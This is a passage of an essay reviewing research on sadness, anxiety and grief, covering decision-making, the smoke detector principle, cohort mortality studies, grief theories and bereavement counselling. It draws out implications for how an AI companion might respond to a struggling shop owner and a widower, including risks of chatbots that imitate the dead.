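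Later findings are mixed. Sharma and colleagues found ten studies of how moods or feelings affect people's susceptibility to misleading information. Six found no effect, two found that negative feelings protected people, and two found that negative feelings made them more susceptible. Forgas ran one of the two studies that found protection. The count is rough because the studies measured different things. One of the two that found greater susceptibility, for example, measured how easily people catch other people's bad feelings. One of the six studies that found no effect compared sad, angry, happy, serene and neutral volunteers. The sad volunteers were as easily misled as the others, but they were the most confident in their false memories.

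Sharma and colleagues also cite a review more favourable to Forgas, which found that a bad mood protects against false memories that arise without outside suggestion. Even so, the benefit may depend on when someone is sad. In *Eyewitness memory*, Thorley, Dewhurst and colleagues showed volunteers a video of an ordinary conversation. Being in a bad mood only while watching made no difference to how many correct details they later recalled, being in one only while recalling reduced the number, and being in one both times increased it. The increase probably reflects a known tendency to remember things better in the mood in which one learned them, rather than an effect specific to sadness.

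*The effect of mood on shaping belief and recollection following false feedback* (2024) found that people in negative moods held on to accurate memories better when someone wrongly challenged those memories. But if sad people resist correct challenges just as much, a sad business owner may ignore an accountant who has found a real mistake.

### Sadness and impatience about money

Sadness seems to worsen at least one kind of decision that matters to a struggling business, the choice between money now and a larger sum later. Lerner, Li and Weber (2013) offered people this choice in *The Financial Costs of Sadness*. To avoid waiting three months, the typical sad participant accepted between 13% and 34% less than the typical participant in a neutral mood. If someone in a neutral mood would take £80 today instead of £100 in three months, a sad person would take about £53 to £70.

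Two further results suggest that sadness specifically was responsible. Disgusted participants were no more impatient than neutral ones, so unpleasant feelings in general do not have this effect. Sad people were also more impatient only when they could have something immediately. They might accept a much smaller payment today to avoid a three-month wait, yet be as patient as anyone else when choosing between a payment in a year and a larger one three months after that.

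The experiments compared moods, and being sad doesn't give anyone a better reason to want money now, as being behind with the rent might. For the shop owner, the danger is a dealer who offers to buy all the stock for cash this week, or a lender who promises the money tonight. An AI that noticed the owner was low could reasonably suggest waiting until the weekend before signing, whether or not it also tried to cheer them up.

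### Rumination as problem-solving

The most ambitious claim for the usefulness of depression is that it evolved to help people analyse complex problems, which Andrews and Thomson (2009) propose in *The bright side of being blue*. On their view, depression exists to support rumination, which is repetitive thinking about one's troubles. A serious problem triggers the depression, which then holds the person's attention on it. Andrews and Thomson argue that because the mind has limited capacity, this sustained analysis leaves the person less able to concentrate on anything else. In a critical post on Why Evolution Is True, *Is depression an evolutionary adaptation?* (2009), the biologist Jerry Coyne summarises how the theory explains the other symptoms. On this account, losing interest in company, food and sex frees the person to think about the problem, which is often a social one.

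The theory fits the shop owner's evenings well, since the owner can't follow a film because the rent keeps coming to mind. In this theory, low mood moves effort from action into thought, whereas in Nesse's account it saves effort. If the theory is right, an AI that distracts the owner every evening interrupts thinking the owner needs to do.

Many researchers doubt that sadness improves judgement. Yarkoni (2010), in *what's adaptive about depression?*, prefers theories in which low mood serves a purpose it could also have served for our mammalian ancestors, such as signalling defeat. Other mammals do not seem to ruminate over complex analytical problems, so Andrews and Thomson need a separate explanation for humans. Andrews and Thomson point out that depressed people often believe their ruminations give them insight, but people with depression would probably believe this whether or not it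 was true. Clinicians often see rumination as a symptom because it is so hard to stop.

Two experiments published in 2010 are relevant to whether rumination helps people solve problems. In the first, volunteers worked on anagrams, some of which had no solution. Those who tended to ruminate about themselves were more likely to get stuck on the impossible ones. That might only show that some people are stubborn in general, so the second experiment induced rumination by asking volunteers to think about themselves, their personality and their goals in life. These volunteers got stuck more often than others who were given a distraction.

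Andrews and Thomson could reasonably reply that their theory predicts people who ruminate will do badly at unrelated tasks, and the anagrams were unrelated to the participants' problems. But if rumination draws attention back to a person's own problems, we might expect the participants who ruminated to abandon the anagrams early, as the depressed inpatients in the earlier experiment did. Instead, these participants kept going. Low mood may make people quit sooner, while self-focused rumination may make them persist for too long. If so, the owner's sleepless nights could be prolonging the shop's decline.

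More recent work has approached the theory indirectly. PsyPost's *Adults with depression show a negative attentional bias* describes a meta-analysis whose lead researcher, Jessica Hur, came to the subject through the rumination hypothesis. Depressed adults paid more attention to negative material, but only on certain tasks. This doesn't show that they were better at solving their problems. A direct test would follow people with real problems, such as a failing shop or a bad marriage, and check whether those who ruminated more reached better solutions.

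### Where mild sadness may help

The largest review of depression and accuracy, *Depression and accuracy of judgment* (Yeung, Lam and Chan, August 2026), combined 151 samples totalling 33,043 participants. Overall, depressed people were slightly less accurate, by 0.09 standard deviations. The 2012 result was in the opposite direction, but both figures are so close to zero that someone's mood barely predicts how good their judgement is.

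The average combines tasks with different results. Yeung and colleagues found that realism was more likely when people judged how much control they had, when the task was analytically complex, and when it concerned themselves. Distortion was more likely in severe clinical depression, and when the task was simple, concerned other people or involved ambiguous social information. Asia Research News' *Lingnan University joint study shows that a depressive mood may encourage sound* reports that people in a depressive mood were better at spotting liars in videos, which the researchers count as a complex task, but worse at reading other people's emotions. Both tasks involve judging other people, so it is hard to tell in advance which kind of task a real decision resembles.

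Hodar Lam, who led the study, suggests that a depressive mood could trigger useful analytical rumination. The meta-analysis cannot confirm this, because a difference in accuracy between groups does not show its cause. Studies that did not mention depressive realism found distortion more often, so researchers' expectations may also have influenced the findings.

Mild sadness seems most likely to help the shop owner judge how much their own efforts affect sales. That is a complex, personal question about control, and a slightly low owner may be a little less likely to overestimate their influence. The advantage on such tasks is slight, according to the university's announcement. They may be no better at remembering what the landlord said, and are probably more tempted by quick cash. If the low mood deepens into severe depression, they are also more likely to misread their spouse or the bank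 manager. An AI that lifts the owner's mood therefore makes their judgement only very slightly less accurate, provided it doesn't do so by telling them the shop will be fine. It could more than make up for that loss by showing them last year's sales next to this year's.

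## How anxiety works as an alarm, and when it is safe to quiet it

Anxiety has a more obvious use than sadness, because the harm it concerns may still be avoidable. A shop owner who dreads a letter from the tax office may be right to, and the dread may prompt the owner to answer it before the deadline. But the owner probably feels the same dread about dozens of letters that turn out to be harmless. Anyone who builds an AI to spare people needless anxiety has to know why people have so many false alarms, and which ones the AI can quiet without putting them at risk.

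### The smoke detector rule

People put up with smoke detectors that go off over burnt toast because a detector that ignored faint smoke might also ignore the start of a fire. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, argues that natural selection made anxiety similarly sensitive, along with pain, coughing and vomiting. Each of these responses does little harm compared with the harm it can prevent, so even a well-adjusted system will often produce one when there is no danger.

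The rule comes from comparing two costs. Let c be the cost of responding, H the harm that a real danger does to someone who fails to respond, and p the probability that the danger is real. Someone who responds pays c either way. Someone who doesn't respond pays nothing if there is no danger and H if there is, which averages out at p × H. Responding is therefore worthwhile when

c < p × H, or equivalently when p > c/H

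In Nesse's example, someone hears a noise that might be a lion. Running away uses 100 calories and an attack would do harm equal to losing 10,000, so running is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%.

This version assumes that running gives complete protection. Nesse (2004), in *What's Your Law?*, gave a more general version, in which the response must do less harm than it is expected to prevent. If running reduced the calories lost in an attack only from 10,000 to 6,000, it would save 4,000, and the threshold would rise to 2.5%. Both versions apply to all-or-nothing responses, such as a panic attack, and Nesse has a separate rule for responses that vary in strength.

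The shop owner's letters fit the same rule. Suppose an alarming letter causes the owner one hour of anxiety, which makes them open and deal with it, and ignoring a letter that matters leads to 100 hours of distress and extra work. The threshold is again 1%. Among letters with exactly a 1% chance of mattering, 99 alarms in 100 are false. This is the upper limit, though Nesse writes as if it were the share for all alarms. The owner will also be anxious about letters that are more likely to matter, and at a 5% chance, 95 alarms in 100 are false.

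So a person can have false alarms nearly all the time without anything being wrong with them. Those false alarms aren't necessarily good for the person, because natural selection depends only on survival and reproduction, and the person also has reason to care how an hour of dread feels. If including the dread raises the harm of a false alarm from 1 to 3, the threshold rises to 3%, and the person would be better off with no alarm about a letter that has a 2% chance of mattering.

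### What an AI gains by telling risks apart

Suppose the owner gets 1,000 alarming letters. Each of 800 has a 0.1% chance of mattering, and each of the other 200 has a 5% chance, so on average 10.8 will matter. Suppose too that when an AI calms the owner about a letter, the owner leaves it unopened.

| What the AI does | Hours of anxiety | Hours lost to ignored letters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
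| Leaves every alarm alone | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Quiets every alarm | 0 | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| Quiets only the alarms about 0.1% letters | 200 | 80 | 280 |

About 989 of the 1,000 alarms are false, and the owner would lose nothing if an AI quieted only those. But an AI that can't tell which letters matter, and so quiets every alarm, leaves the owner slightly worse off than having no AI. An AI that can separate false alarms from real ones removes 80% of the anxiety and causes the owner to ignore less than one letter that mattered.

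Nesse applies similar reasoning to medicine. Doctors can often suppress a cough or a fever safely because the response is stronger than necessary. But a patient who takes too much cough suppressant after surgery may get pneumonia.

Even after the AI has sorted the letters, 190 of the 200 remaining alarms are false, so a long run of harmless letters is a poor reason to ignore the next one with a 5% chance of mattering. An AI could easily encourage this mistake by remembering every past worry and reminding the owner how few came true.

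Better information helps more than reassurance because it changes which alarms are worth having. *The “Clinician’s illusion” and the epidemiology, diagnosis and treatment of depressive disorders* recounts another of Nesse's examples, in which an impala hears a sound behind a bush that is too loud for a mouse but may not be a lion. The impala can't safely stay to find out, so it does better to panic early. The shop owner usually can find out; for example, an AI with permission to read the post could tell within seconds whether an envelope from the bank holds a final demand or a new privacy policy.

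These gains depend on the AI's estimates. In the example, each 0.1% letter that the AI rightly dismisses saves the owner 0.9 hours on average, and each 5% letter that it wrongly dismisses loses them 4. It could wrongly dismiss up to 180 of the 200 riskier letters before the owner would be better off without it. That margin disappears if the owner could lose their home by ignoring a letter that matters, which we count as 1,000 hours. The threshold then falls to 0.1%, so dismissing the safer letters gains the owner nothing on average, and each riskier letter that the AI wrongly dismisses loses them 49 hours. An AI that gets the probability right can therefore still give harmful reassurance if it misjudges how bad the outcome would be.

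An AI has to work from what people tell it. Someone might write that they feel panicky whenever their partner's car pulls into the drive, without mentioning that the partner hit them last winter. An AI that sees only the message might take this for ordinary nerves and suggest a breathing exercise. But the person's anxiety is based on things the AI doesn't know, so it is evidence of danger as well as something to relieve. Before treating an alarm as false, the AI should ask what the person thinks might happen and whether it has happened before.

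### How an alarm can stay too sensitive

The smoke detector rule explains why false alarms are normal, but not why some people have many more than others. *Adaptive function and correlates of anxiety during a pandemic* attributes the difference to how much evidence people need before they accept that a threat is present. People with a lower threshold feel anxious more often, and the best threshold is lower where threats are common. An owner whose low threshold made sense during a year of final demands for payment might keep it for years after paying off the debts.

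Meacham and Bergstrom (2016), in *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience*, show how even someone who learns perfectly can develop maladaptive anxiety. They imagine a fox that repeatedly comes across burrows. Digging up a burrow gives the fox a payoff of 1 if it holds a rabbit and −1 if it holds a badger. Badgers occupy a quarter of the burrows in good surroundings and three quarters in bad ones. The fox starts out thinking that good and bad surroundings are equally likely, and can learn more only by digging.

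With these numbers, each badger triples the odds that the surroundings are bad, and each rabbit divides them by three. After one badger the fox puts the chance of bad surroundings at 75%, and it should still dig, because what it learns could help it at many later burrows. Once it has met two more badgers than rabbits, the chance reaches 90% and it should stop. But a fox that stops digging learns nothing more, so one that was merely unlucky never finds out. After 20 burrows, 11.1% of the foxes in good surroundings wrongly believed they were probably in bad ones. Only 0.2% of the foxes in bad surroundings made the opposite mistake, because a fox that is too confident keeps digging and soon meets more badgers.

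Meacham and Bergstrom do not claim that the model accounts for any particular anxiety disorder, but it does suggest how an AI could help an owner who had two frightening letters in January and has left the post unopened since. Soothing the owner about the pile would leave their belief about it unchanged, whereas going through it with them would supply the evidence they have been missing. A more optimistic fox would, on average, lose more to the extra badgers than it gained, but the owner can do better because an AI can read the letters first and lose almost nothing by doing so.

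### Whether anxious people are safer

If being an anxious person protects people from danger, anxious people should have fewer fatal accidents. William Lee, Michael Wadsworth and Matthew Hotopf tested this in 2006, using a survey that has followed people born in Britain during one week of March 1946. Jarrett reported in *Don’t worry, anxiety has its benefits* (2006) that 0.1% of the anxious participants died in accidents before the age of 25, compared with 0.72% of the others. After 25, the anxious participants had a higher death rate because more of them died of illness.

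*The risks of unconcern* (Ristvedt, 2024) gives the numbers behind those percentages. When the participants were 13, their teachers described each of them as "not at all", "somewhat" or "very" anxious. So few were very anxious that the researchers combined the last two groups. Of 4,070 children, 2,222 counted as low in anxiety and 1,848 as high. Sixteen children in the low-anxiety group and two in the high-anxiety group died in accidents before age 25. Two of the 18 were female, one from each group.

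The death rate in the low-anxiety group was 5.9 times as high as in the high-anxiety group, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.3 to 25.5. There were two deaths among the anxious children, compared with the roughly 13 we would expect at the other group's rate, so the finding depends on a difference of about 11 deaths. Non-fatal accidents were much more common, and their rates differed much less. Each year, the low-anxiety group had about 8.6 accidents needing hospital treatment per 100 people, and the high-anxiety group had about 7.2.

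Lee later looked for the same effect in far more data. *Does anxiety keep you safe?*, the abstract of an undated talk in Arizona, describes the results. Its title mentions seven European cohorts, but its text refers to six datasets, which covered 125,923 people, of whom 12,648 died. The more anxious half were no less likely to die of injuries by age 30, whether they were men or women, and they were more likely to die overall. Lee considered whether the 2006 result was due to chance, or whether high anxiety was once useful but no longer is.

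Lee does not seem to have published this analysis in full. Exaly's *List of Publications by Year* (2024) includes the 2006 paper but nothing that matches the later work. The abstract gives neither the number of injury deaths nor any confidence intervals, so we can't tell how large a benefit the data rule out. The analysis is still better evidence than 18 deaths in one cohort, and it is easier to believe because it contradicts Lee's own earlier finding.

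*Adolescent affective symptoms and mortality* (Archer, Kuh and colleagues, 2018) used a better measure to study the same 1946 cohort. It combined teachers' answers to ten questions at ages 13 and 15, whereas Lee's team had relied on a single question. The study followed 3,884 people to the age of 68. By then, 18.6% of those with severe symptoms in adolescence had died, compared with 10.8% of those with few or none. The death rate in the severe group was still 61% higher after adjustment for social class, childhood illness and other differences. Moderate symptoms made no clear difference. The study found no sign that symptoms were protective, but only four people with severe symptoms died from accidents, violence or suicide, too few to test Lee's original claim. The ten questions also covered gloom and tiredness, so the extra deaths may have more to do with depression than with anxiety.

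The largest body of evidence concerns neuroticism, the personality trait of being prone to worry and other unpleasant emotions. In *Personality and Mortality Risk*, McGeehan, Sutin and colleagues (2025) found 48 suitable studies and pooled data from 28 of them, including 46 results on neuroticism from 475,263 people. Each step up the neuroticism scale, which in most studies was one standard deviation, was associated with a 3% higher death rate (confidence interval 2% to 4%). The association was stronger in younger samples. It shrank to about 1% in studies that adjusted for health behaviours such as smoking, which suggests that anxious people die sooner partly because of how they cope.

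A difference of 3% is tiny, and it covers deaths from all causes. Accidents kill far fewer people than heart disease or cancer, so neuroticism could prevent some accidents and still raise total deaths. One of the pooled studies, *When Is Higher Neuroticism Protective Against Death?* (Gale, Čukić and colleagues, 2017), followed 321,456 middle-aged and older people in the UK for about six years and reported deaths from external causes separately. These deaths were 20% more common for each standard deviation increase in neuroticism. After adjustment for health, habits and social position, the difference fell to 4% and was no longer statistically significant. External causes include suicide as well as accidents, so neuroticism could still slightly reduce road deaths without this showing in the combined figure.

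Gale and colleagues also found the best recent evidence in favour of worry. Neuroticism was associated with 6% more deaths from all causes at first, but with 7% fewer after they adjusted for how people rated their own health. People who scored high on worry and vulnerability in particular were less likely to die. Perhaps worriers notice symptoms and see a doctor sooner. But anxious people tend to rate their health as worse, so if two people both call their health "fair", the more anxious one may be healthier. McGeehan and colleagues left out results that adjusted for self-rated health, so their average doesn't show which explanation is right.

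Research on cancer patients gives some support to the idea that worriers notice symptoms. Ristvedt describes a study of 69 people with rectal cancer, which usually first shows itself as blood in the stool. The third of patients who were least inclined to avoid harm typically took 30 weeks to realise that their symptoms might be serious, compared with 9 and 12 weeks in the other two groups. A standard anxiety questionnaire showed no such difference in the same patients. In a larger study of bowel cancers, men low in anxiety took 17 weeks and more anxious men took 2, but the more anxious women took longer than the less anxious ones, 26 weeks compared with 9. The anxious women may have attributed vague symptoms to stress. The patients also estimated these delays after their diagnosis, when memory may be unreliable.

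These findings suggest that an AI may sometimes need to raise an alarm. A man who mentions months of bleeding in passing may need someone to tell him to see a doctor this week. A woman who has worried about her stomach for six months may need the same advice, and an AI that treated her worry only as stress would repeat a mistake she may already be making.

Studies of diagnosed anxiety show little sign of a benefit either. *The risk of all-cause mortality associated with anxiety* (Russell, Minhas and colleagues, 2023) compared 345,903 UK general practice patients who had an anxiety diagnosis with 691,449 who did not. Those with a diagnosis had a slightly higher risk of death, and the risk varied with the type of anxiety. *Lifetime experience of multiple common mental disorders and 19-year mortality*, which followed a Canadian cohort, found that generalised anxiety disorder did not predict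 death, but that people with panic disorder had more than twice the risk of death of those without it.

### Being an anxious person and being afraid

All these studies compare generally more anxious people with generally less anxious people. None of them tests whether fear protects someone in danger. A person might worry little from day to day and still jump out of the way of a lorry.

The smoke detector rule gives a reason to expect different answers. In the letters example, an owner with a threshold of 1% reacts to the 200 riskier letters and catches ten of the 10.8 that matter. A more anxious owner, who reacts to all 1,000, has five times as many alarms and catches less than one more letter that matters. An owner with no alarm misses every letter that matters. Comparing the first two owners would show almost no benefit from anxiety, even though both depend on it. People born with little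 fear are a better guide to what happens without the alarm.

Animal research also separates anxiety about a possible threat from fear of a present one. *Modeling Trait Anxiety* describes experiments in which rats that smelled a cat stopped what they were doing and checked for danger, while rats that met a cat froze or ran for their burrows. Anti-anxiety drugs changed the response to the smell much more than the response to the cat. If people are similar, it may be possible to relieve much of their everyday worry without weakening their response to an obvious threat. But a rat that no longer checks when it smells a cat may not see the cat until it is close.

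Based on the cohort studies, an AI has little reason to fear that calming a chronic worrier about very unlikely dangers will shorten that person's life. The studies don't support calming someone who has just noticed a sign of real danger, such as the smell of gas.

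## What grief does, and when treating it helps

Grief is harder to explain than anxiety because it comes after the harm is done. A man whose wife has died cannot bring her back by missing her, yet he may sleep badly and see nobody for months. If he talks to an AI every night, its designers need to know whether easing his grief would interrupt something useful, and whether attempts to ease grief work.

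### Three accounts of why people grieve

The psychologist John Archer holds that grief is a by-product of attachment and has no use of its own. People form attachments that persist while the other person is away, and animals that lose their kin go looking for them. In Archer's view, natural selection kept these bonds because they are so valuable while both parties are alive, even though they cause pain when one dies. He thinks grief does too much damage to have evolved for its own sake. Nesse (2005) summarises this theory in *An Evolutionary Framework for Understanding Grief* before disputing it.

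Animal research supports the link between grief and attachment. *On the nature of grief* describes experiments on prairie voles, small rodents that often form lasting pairs. Males separated from a female partner spent more time investigating her scent, but males that had never bonded with the female they lived with did not.

Nesse suspects that natural selection shaped grief directly, as a special kind of sadness. A mother whose child has just drowned searches, calls for help and gets her other children out of the water. Later she keeps them away from the river and keeps thinking about what she could have done. A mother who did none of this might suffer less and live longer, but her other children would be in more danger. People who dread such pain also take more care of their relatives before any loss. So the benefit goes mainly to the griever's family, and Nesse calls much of the pain of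 losing a relative "useful only for our genes".

Nesse's main argument against Archer is that natural selection made pain stop after a wound heals, so it should also have made attachment stop after a death. But a missing person may still come back. White and Fessler (2017), in *An evolutionary account of vigilance in grief*, point out that temporary separations are more common than deaths, and that giving up too early on a living partner would usually have harmed our ancestors more than searching too long for a dead one. This is another example of the smoke detector rule, and it would explain why people often mistake a sight or sound for the person who died. In one sample of elderly widows, 30% reported hearing their husband a month after his death, and 6% did after three months.

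In a third account, grieving is a form of learning. The psychologist Mary-Frances O'Connor explains it in Scientific American's *Grief Is a Learning Experience*. A person remembers the funeral but still expects, out of habit, their partner to come home. A mother may keep buying soy milk for a daughter who has died. Such expectations change only with experience, so someone who spent the month after a death in a coma would still have all their grieving to do when they woke. *Adapting to Loss* (2025) turns a similar idea into a computer model, in which painful remembering helps the mourner unlearn old habits so that they can find other sources of reward.

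We can illustrate the idea with a simpler rule. Let E be how strongly the widower expects his wife to respond when he turns to her, starting at 1. Suppose E falls by a tenth each time he gets no response. After 20 such moments, E is 0.9^20, or about 0.12. If he avoids the friends they shared and the walks they took, he has fewer of these moments, and E stays high however many months go by.

### Evidence that could separate the accounts

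The three accounts could each be right about a different part of grief, but they make different predictions.

| Account | People who grieve little should | Grief should be stronger or longer when |
|---|---|---|
| By-product of attachment (Archer) | Have had weaker attachments, but cope better after a loss | The attachment was stronger |
| Specialised sadness (Nesse) | Take less care to prevent further losses | The dead person was a closer relative, or had more childbearing years ahead, even if the emotional bond was no closer |
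| Learning | Have fewer habits and plans to revise, or revise them faster | The mourner avoids reminders that the person has gone |

Nesse cites studies in which grief increased with genetic relatedness and was greatest after the death of a child just entering adulthood. Some of these studies used estimates of how intense grief would be, which may reflect what people think they ought to feel. People are also usually emotionally closer to their closer genetic relatives, and Nesse accepts that it is difficult to separate the effects of emotional closeness and relatedness.

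Nesse also looked for people who didn't grieve, hoping to find out how the lack of grief had impaired their lives. He used data from a study in which older couples were interviewed and those who lost a spouse were followed up. Six months after the death, 17% said that they had never felt intense pain or grief over it. Those who grieved little had had marriages comparable to other people's, and they seemed to adapt well after the death. These findings fit poorly with Archer's theory, which suggests that their attachments should have been weaker, and with Nesse's expectation that they would be impaired.

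But almost everyone felt some grief. Six people said they had never felt grief, felt lonely or missed their spouse, but three of them also reported painful waves of missing their spouse in the past month. A study of elderly spouses also can't test whether grief helps parents protect their children.

The evidence for the learning account is mixed too. *On the nature of grief* describes a survey about 325 horses that had lost a companion. According to their owners, horses that spent time with the body showed fewer lasting changes in arousal and vocalisation over the next six months, as we might expect if seeing the body helped them learn that the companion was gone. In similar surveys about dogs and cats, seeing the body made no difference.

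Nesse imagines a drug that safely blocks grief, and concludes that whether to use it depends on the person and the situation. Archer's theory and Nesse's both suggest that the person who takes it would lose nothing, but if most people took it, they might take less care of one another. The learning account suggests that the widower should be cautious for his own sake, because a drug that stopped him from remembering his wife with pain might also leave him laying the table for two. Other people might also distrust someone who doesn't seem to grieve. Nesse mentions a man convicted of murdering his wife mainly because he showed so little grief when told of her death.

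### How grief usually runs

When Freud's ideas dominated psychology, many clinicians believed that people who showed no grief were repressing it and would suffer for it later. The psychologist George Bonanno and colleagues tested such beliefs with people who had joined a study before their spouse died. *The Psychobiology of Bereavement and Health* reports that about 66% were resilient, meaning they kept or soon regained fairly stable functioning. Another 14.5% had chronic depression, 10% had been depressed but improved, and 9% had chronic grief. Most of the resilient people still had passing distress, yearning or intrusive thoughts.

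According to Nesse, studies that follow people over time show that delayed grief hardly ever happens. If everyone had to suffer in order to recover, the resilient group would have got worse later. Deliberately working through grief doesn't seem to help either. *Resilience in Cancer Patients* describes a study by Bonanno's team of 68 bereaved people in the US and 78 in China. Among the Americans, those who did more to deliberately process their grief adjusted worse in the long run, and so did those who did more to avoid it. Perhaps people do more of both when their grief is worse to begin with, but the result gives an AI no reason to press a widower who is coping to explore his feelings.

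These findings don't show that an AI could safely take away someone's grief. A man who feels little grief after his wife's death may have adapted to losing her during her long illness. Numbing another man's grief to the same level would not give him that preparation.

Resilience is also less common after some deaths. *Trajectories of prolonged grief one to six years after a natural disaster* (Sveen, Bergh Johannesson and colleagues, 2018) followed bereaved Swedish tourists who had survived the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. Of these, 41% were resilient, 48% recovered gradually and 11% had chronic grief. The loss of a child was the strongest predictor of chronic grief. Still, it is hard to predict how any one person will grieve. *Influence of loss- and restoration-oriented stressors on grief in times of COVID-19* notes that most of the factors linked to resilience have only moderate effects or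 mixed support. An AI would therefore learn more by watching how the widower's grief changes over several months than by trying to classify him in the first week.

An AI helping a bereaved person should also ask what they are distressed about. Nesse describes a widow who was very depressed but seldom thought about her husband. She worried that she would have to leave the neighbourhood where she had always lived, and that nobody would ever look after her again. An AI that treated her distress as yearning for her husband would miss the problem. Helping her work out whether she could afford to stay might relieve much of her distress.

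### When grief counts as a disorder

Both main diagnostic manuals now include prolonged grief disorder. The World Health Organization's manual requires that at least six months have passed since the death, while the American manual requires at least 12. Under the American manual, the bereaved person must also long for the dead person or be preoccupied with them nearly every day, and have at least three of eight further symptoms. *Behavioral interactions and emotional engagement with loss-related objects in bereavement* lists signs of the disorder that include disbelief about the death, avoidance, numbness, loneliness and a sense that life has no meaning. The American manual also requires that the grief cause serious distress or impairment and go beyond what others would expect given the person's culture or religion.

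Estimates of how many bereaved people have the condition vary with the definition and the group. *Inevitable Loss and Prolonged Grief in Police Work* gives 10–15%, with a higher risk after the death of a partner or child and after sudden or violent deaths. O'Connor puts it at one in ten or fewer, and Neuroscience News' *Why Some Brains Are Biologically Unable to Process Loss* at about 5%.

Some researchers object to treating grief as an illness. *Grief and grief support needs in Canada* describes scholarship holding that grief is not a psychological disorder and has no set timetable. Allan Horwitz and Jerome Wakefield, as cited in *On the concept, taxonomy, and transculturality of disordered grief*, see sadness after a loss as a normal response with a biological basis, though culture affects how and when people express it. Nesse adds that until we know why grief exists, any line between normal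 and abnormal grief is essentially arbitrary.

Nesse is right that a limit of 12 months rather than 10 or 14 has no deep justification. But clinicians can also set a limit by asking who gets better with treatment, which doesn't require a theory of what grief is for. Doctors relieve the pain of childbirth even though childbirth is not a disease. O'Connor defends identifying people with prolonged grief on similar grounds, because psychotherapy can help them overcome whatever is stopping them from adapting. An AI could suggest such help to the widower without telling him that he is ill or taking a position on whether he owes his wife his grief.

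### What treatment achieves

Most people's grief eases with time, so a counsellor whose clients all improve may not have helped them. Ricken, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Review of Grief Interventions*, found 12 randomised trials of therapies for grief. Grief fell during treatment in every trial, but the treated group improved more than the comparison group in only seven. Likewise, an AI company that reported only that its bereaved users felt better after six months would not have shown that its AI helped them.

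*The Efficacy of Bereavement Interventions* (Avis, Missler and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest summary, covering 33 reviews of psychological help for bereaved people. Seven reviews supported such help without reservation, 24 supported it with conditions, and two found insufficient or no evidence that it works. Avis and colleagues conclude from these reviews that the help is generally beneficial, but they rated 25 of them as critically low in quality and only three as high. Of those three, one found no robust evidence of benefit for people bereaved by suicide, and another found too little evidence to say whether counselling after a miscarriage works.

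Help for grief appears to work better for people whose grief is severe. One review of 61 controlled studies found a small benefit at the end of treatment, which had disappeared by follow-up. But programmes that accepted only people who were having marked difficulty did about as well as psychotherapy does for other problems. Another review, of 14 randomised trials with 1,655 adults, found that treatment reduced complicated grief (an older name for much the same condition as prolonged grief disorder), but preventive help did not appear to work.

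One review of 11 studies, with 541 adults in total, found that cognitive behavioural treatments had no significant effect on complicated grief. But several later randomised trials found moderate to strong effects in people selected for severe grief, according to *Effectiveness of bereavement counselling through a community‐based organization* (Newsom, Schut and colleagues, 2017). On balance, treatment for prolonged grief probably works, though less reliably than its advocates might hope.

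Newsom and colleagues also ran their own study of 344 adults in Scotland who had asked the charity Cruse for counselling at least six months after a death. All had severe grief or a high risk of it. Trained volunteers gave 156 of them weekly sessions, six on average. The counselling followed the dual-process model, in which a mourner needs to move back and forth between facing the loss and rebuilding daily life. The other 188 had no counselling, mostly because they couldn't find a suitable time or get to the sessions.

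In a study by Newsom and colleagues, the benefit of counselling appeared late, although they had expected it to come early and then fade. After 12 months, the counselled and uncounselled groups had improved by similar amounts. After 18 months, the counselled group averaged 53.6 on a scale of complicated grief, compared with 62.0 for the uncounselled group, a difference of 0.33 standard deviations. If we picked one person from each group at random, the counselled person would have less grief about 59% of the time.

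This result is encouraging because volunteers achieved it in about six sessions, but the study did not randomly assign people to counselling. People who cannot get to a session may be more isolated or have less control over their time, and either could slow their recovery. The benefit appeared only between 12 and 18 months, which nobody had predicted, so another study needs to replicate it before anyone relies on it.

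The evidence that help benefits people who are already coping is much weaker. Reviews that Newsom and colleagues cite found that help soon after a death appeared ineffective, and that programmes did less good when they approached bereaved people than when bereaved people sought them out. Nesse, citing a 2001 review by Henk Schut and colleagues, writes that treatment for ordinary bereavement "is not very effective and can be harmful".

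Counselling could harm someone who is coping by persuading them that something is wrong with them, or by replacing evenings with friends. But according to the 2025 summary, which Schut co-wrote, the main conclusion of the 2001 review was that help works better the more complicated the grief. The two unfavourable reviews in the summary reported a lack of evidence or of effect, not that people got worse. That doesn't rule out harm, because the summary had no separate category for it, and an average effect of zero can include some people who got better and others who got worse. There is therefore fair support for the claim that counselling does ordinary mourners little good, but no proof that it harms them.

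So an AI should not start grief exercises as soon as a user mentions a funeral. The help would be early and unrequested, and most recipients would have recovered anyway. The AI can still answer the widower kindly and help him register the death with the bank. If he asks for help with his grief in November and says nothing has changed since March, he is much more like the people counselling has helped, and the AI should tell him about it.

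### Chatbots that imitate the dead

Some chatbots answer the widower as if his wife were still there, which no counsellor does. Developers usually give a general language model the dead person's messages and facts about their life so that it replies in their style. Some products add a copy of the person's voice or a moving image. When the records don't cover a subject, the system makes a plausible guess. If the widower asks whether his wife would forgive him for missing her last evening in hospital, the reply will sound like her but won't be evidence of what she would have thought.

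*Postmortem avatars in grief therapy* (2026) considers how therapists might use such imitations, and what the risks are. Part of the case for them comes from research on "continuing bonds", the relationships many people keep up with someone who has died, for instance by talking to them. These bonds can help bereaved people, who may still hide them from friends for fear of seeming unwell. A chatbot could give the widower a private place to say what he never said to his wife. In the dual-process model, this counts as facing the loss, which is half of healthy grieving. The risk is that he will fixate on the loss and neglect the rest of his life, which makes prolonged grief disorder more likely.

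The learning account gives a more specific reason to expect harm. In the rule above, the widower's expectation (E) that his wife will respond falls each time she doesn't. Suppose a reply from the chatbot counts as a response from her and closes a tenth of the gap between E and 1. If he gets a reply every second time he turns to her, E settles at around 0.5, whereas without the chatbot it would fall towards zero. If he gets a reply only every tenth time, E settles at around 0.1. A single farewell conversation would hardly matter in the long run, but a chat every night could keep him half expecting her to respond for years.

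He would probably feel better in the meantime. White and Fessler suggest that calls, texts and video chats greatly reduce the sense that a living partner, such as a spouse away on military service, is absent. That comfort does no harm when the partner is coming home. A chatbot might relieve the widower's yearning in the same way while stopping him from learning that his wife is gone, and a mood questionnaire would measure only the relief.

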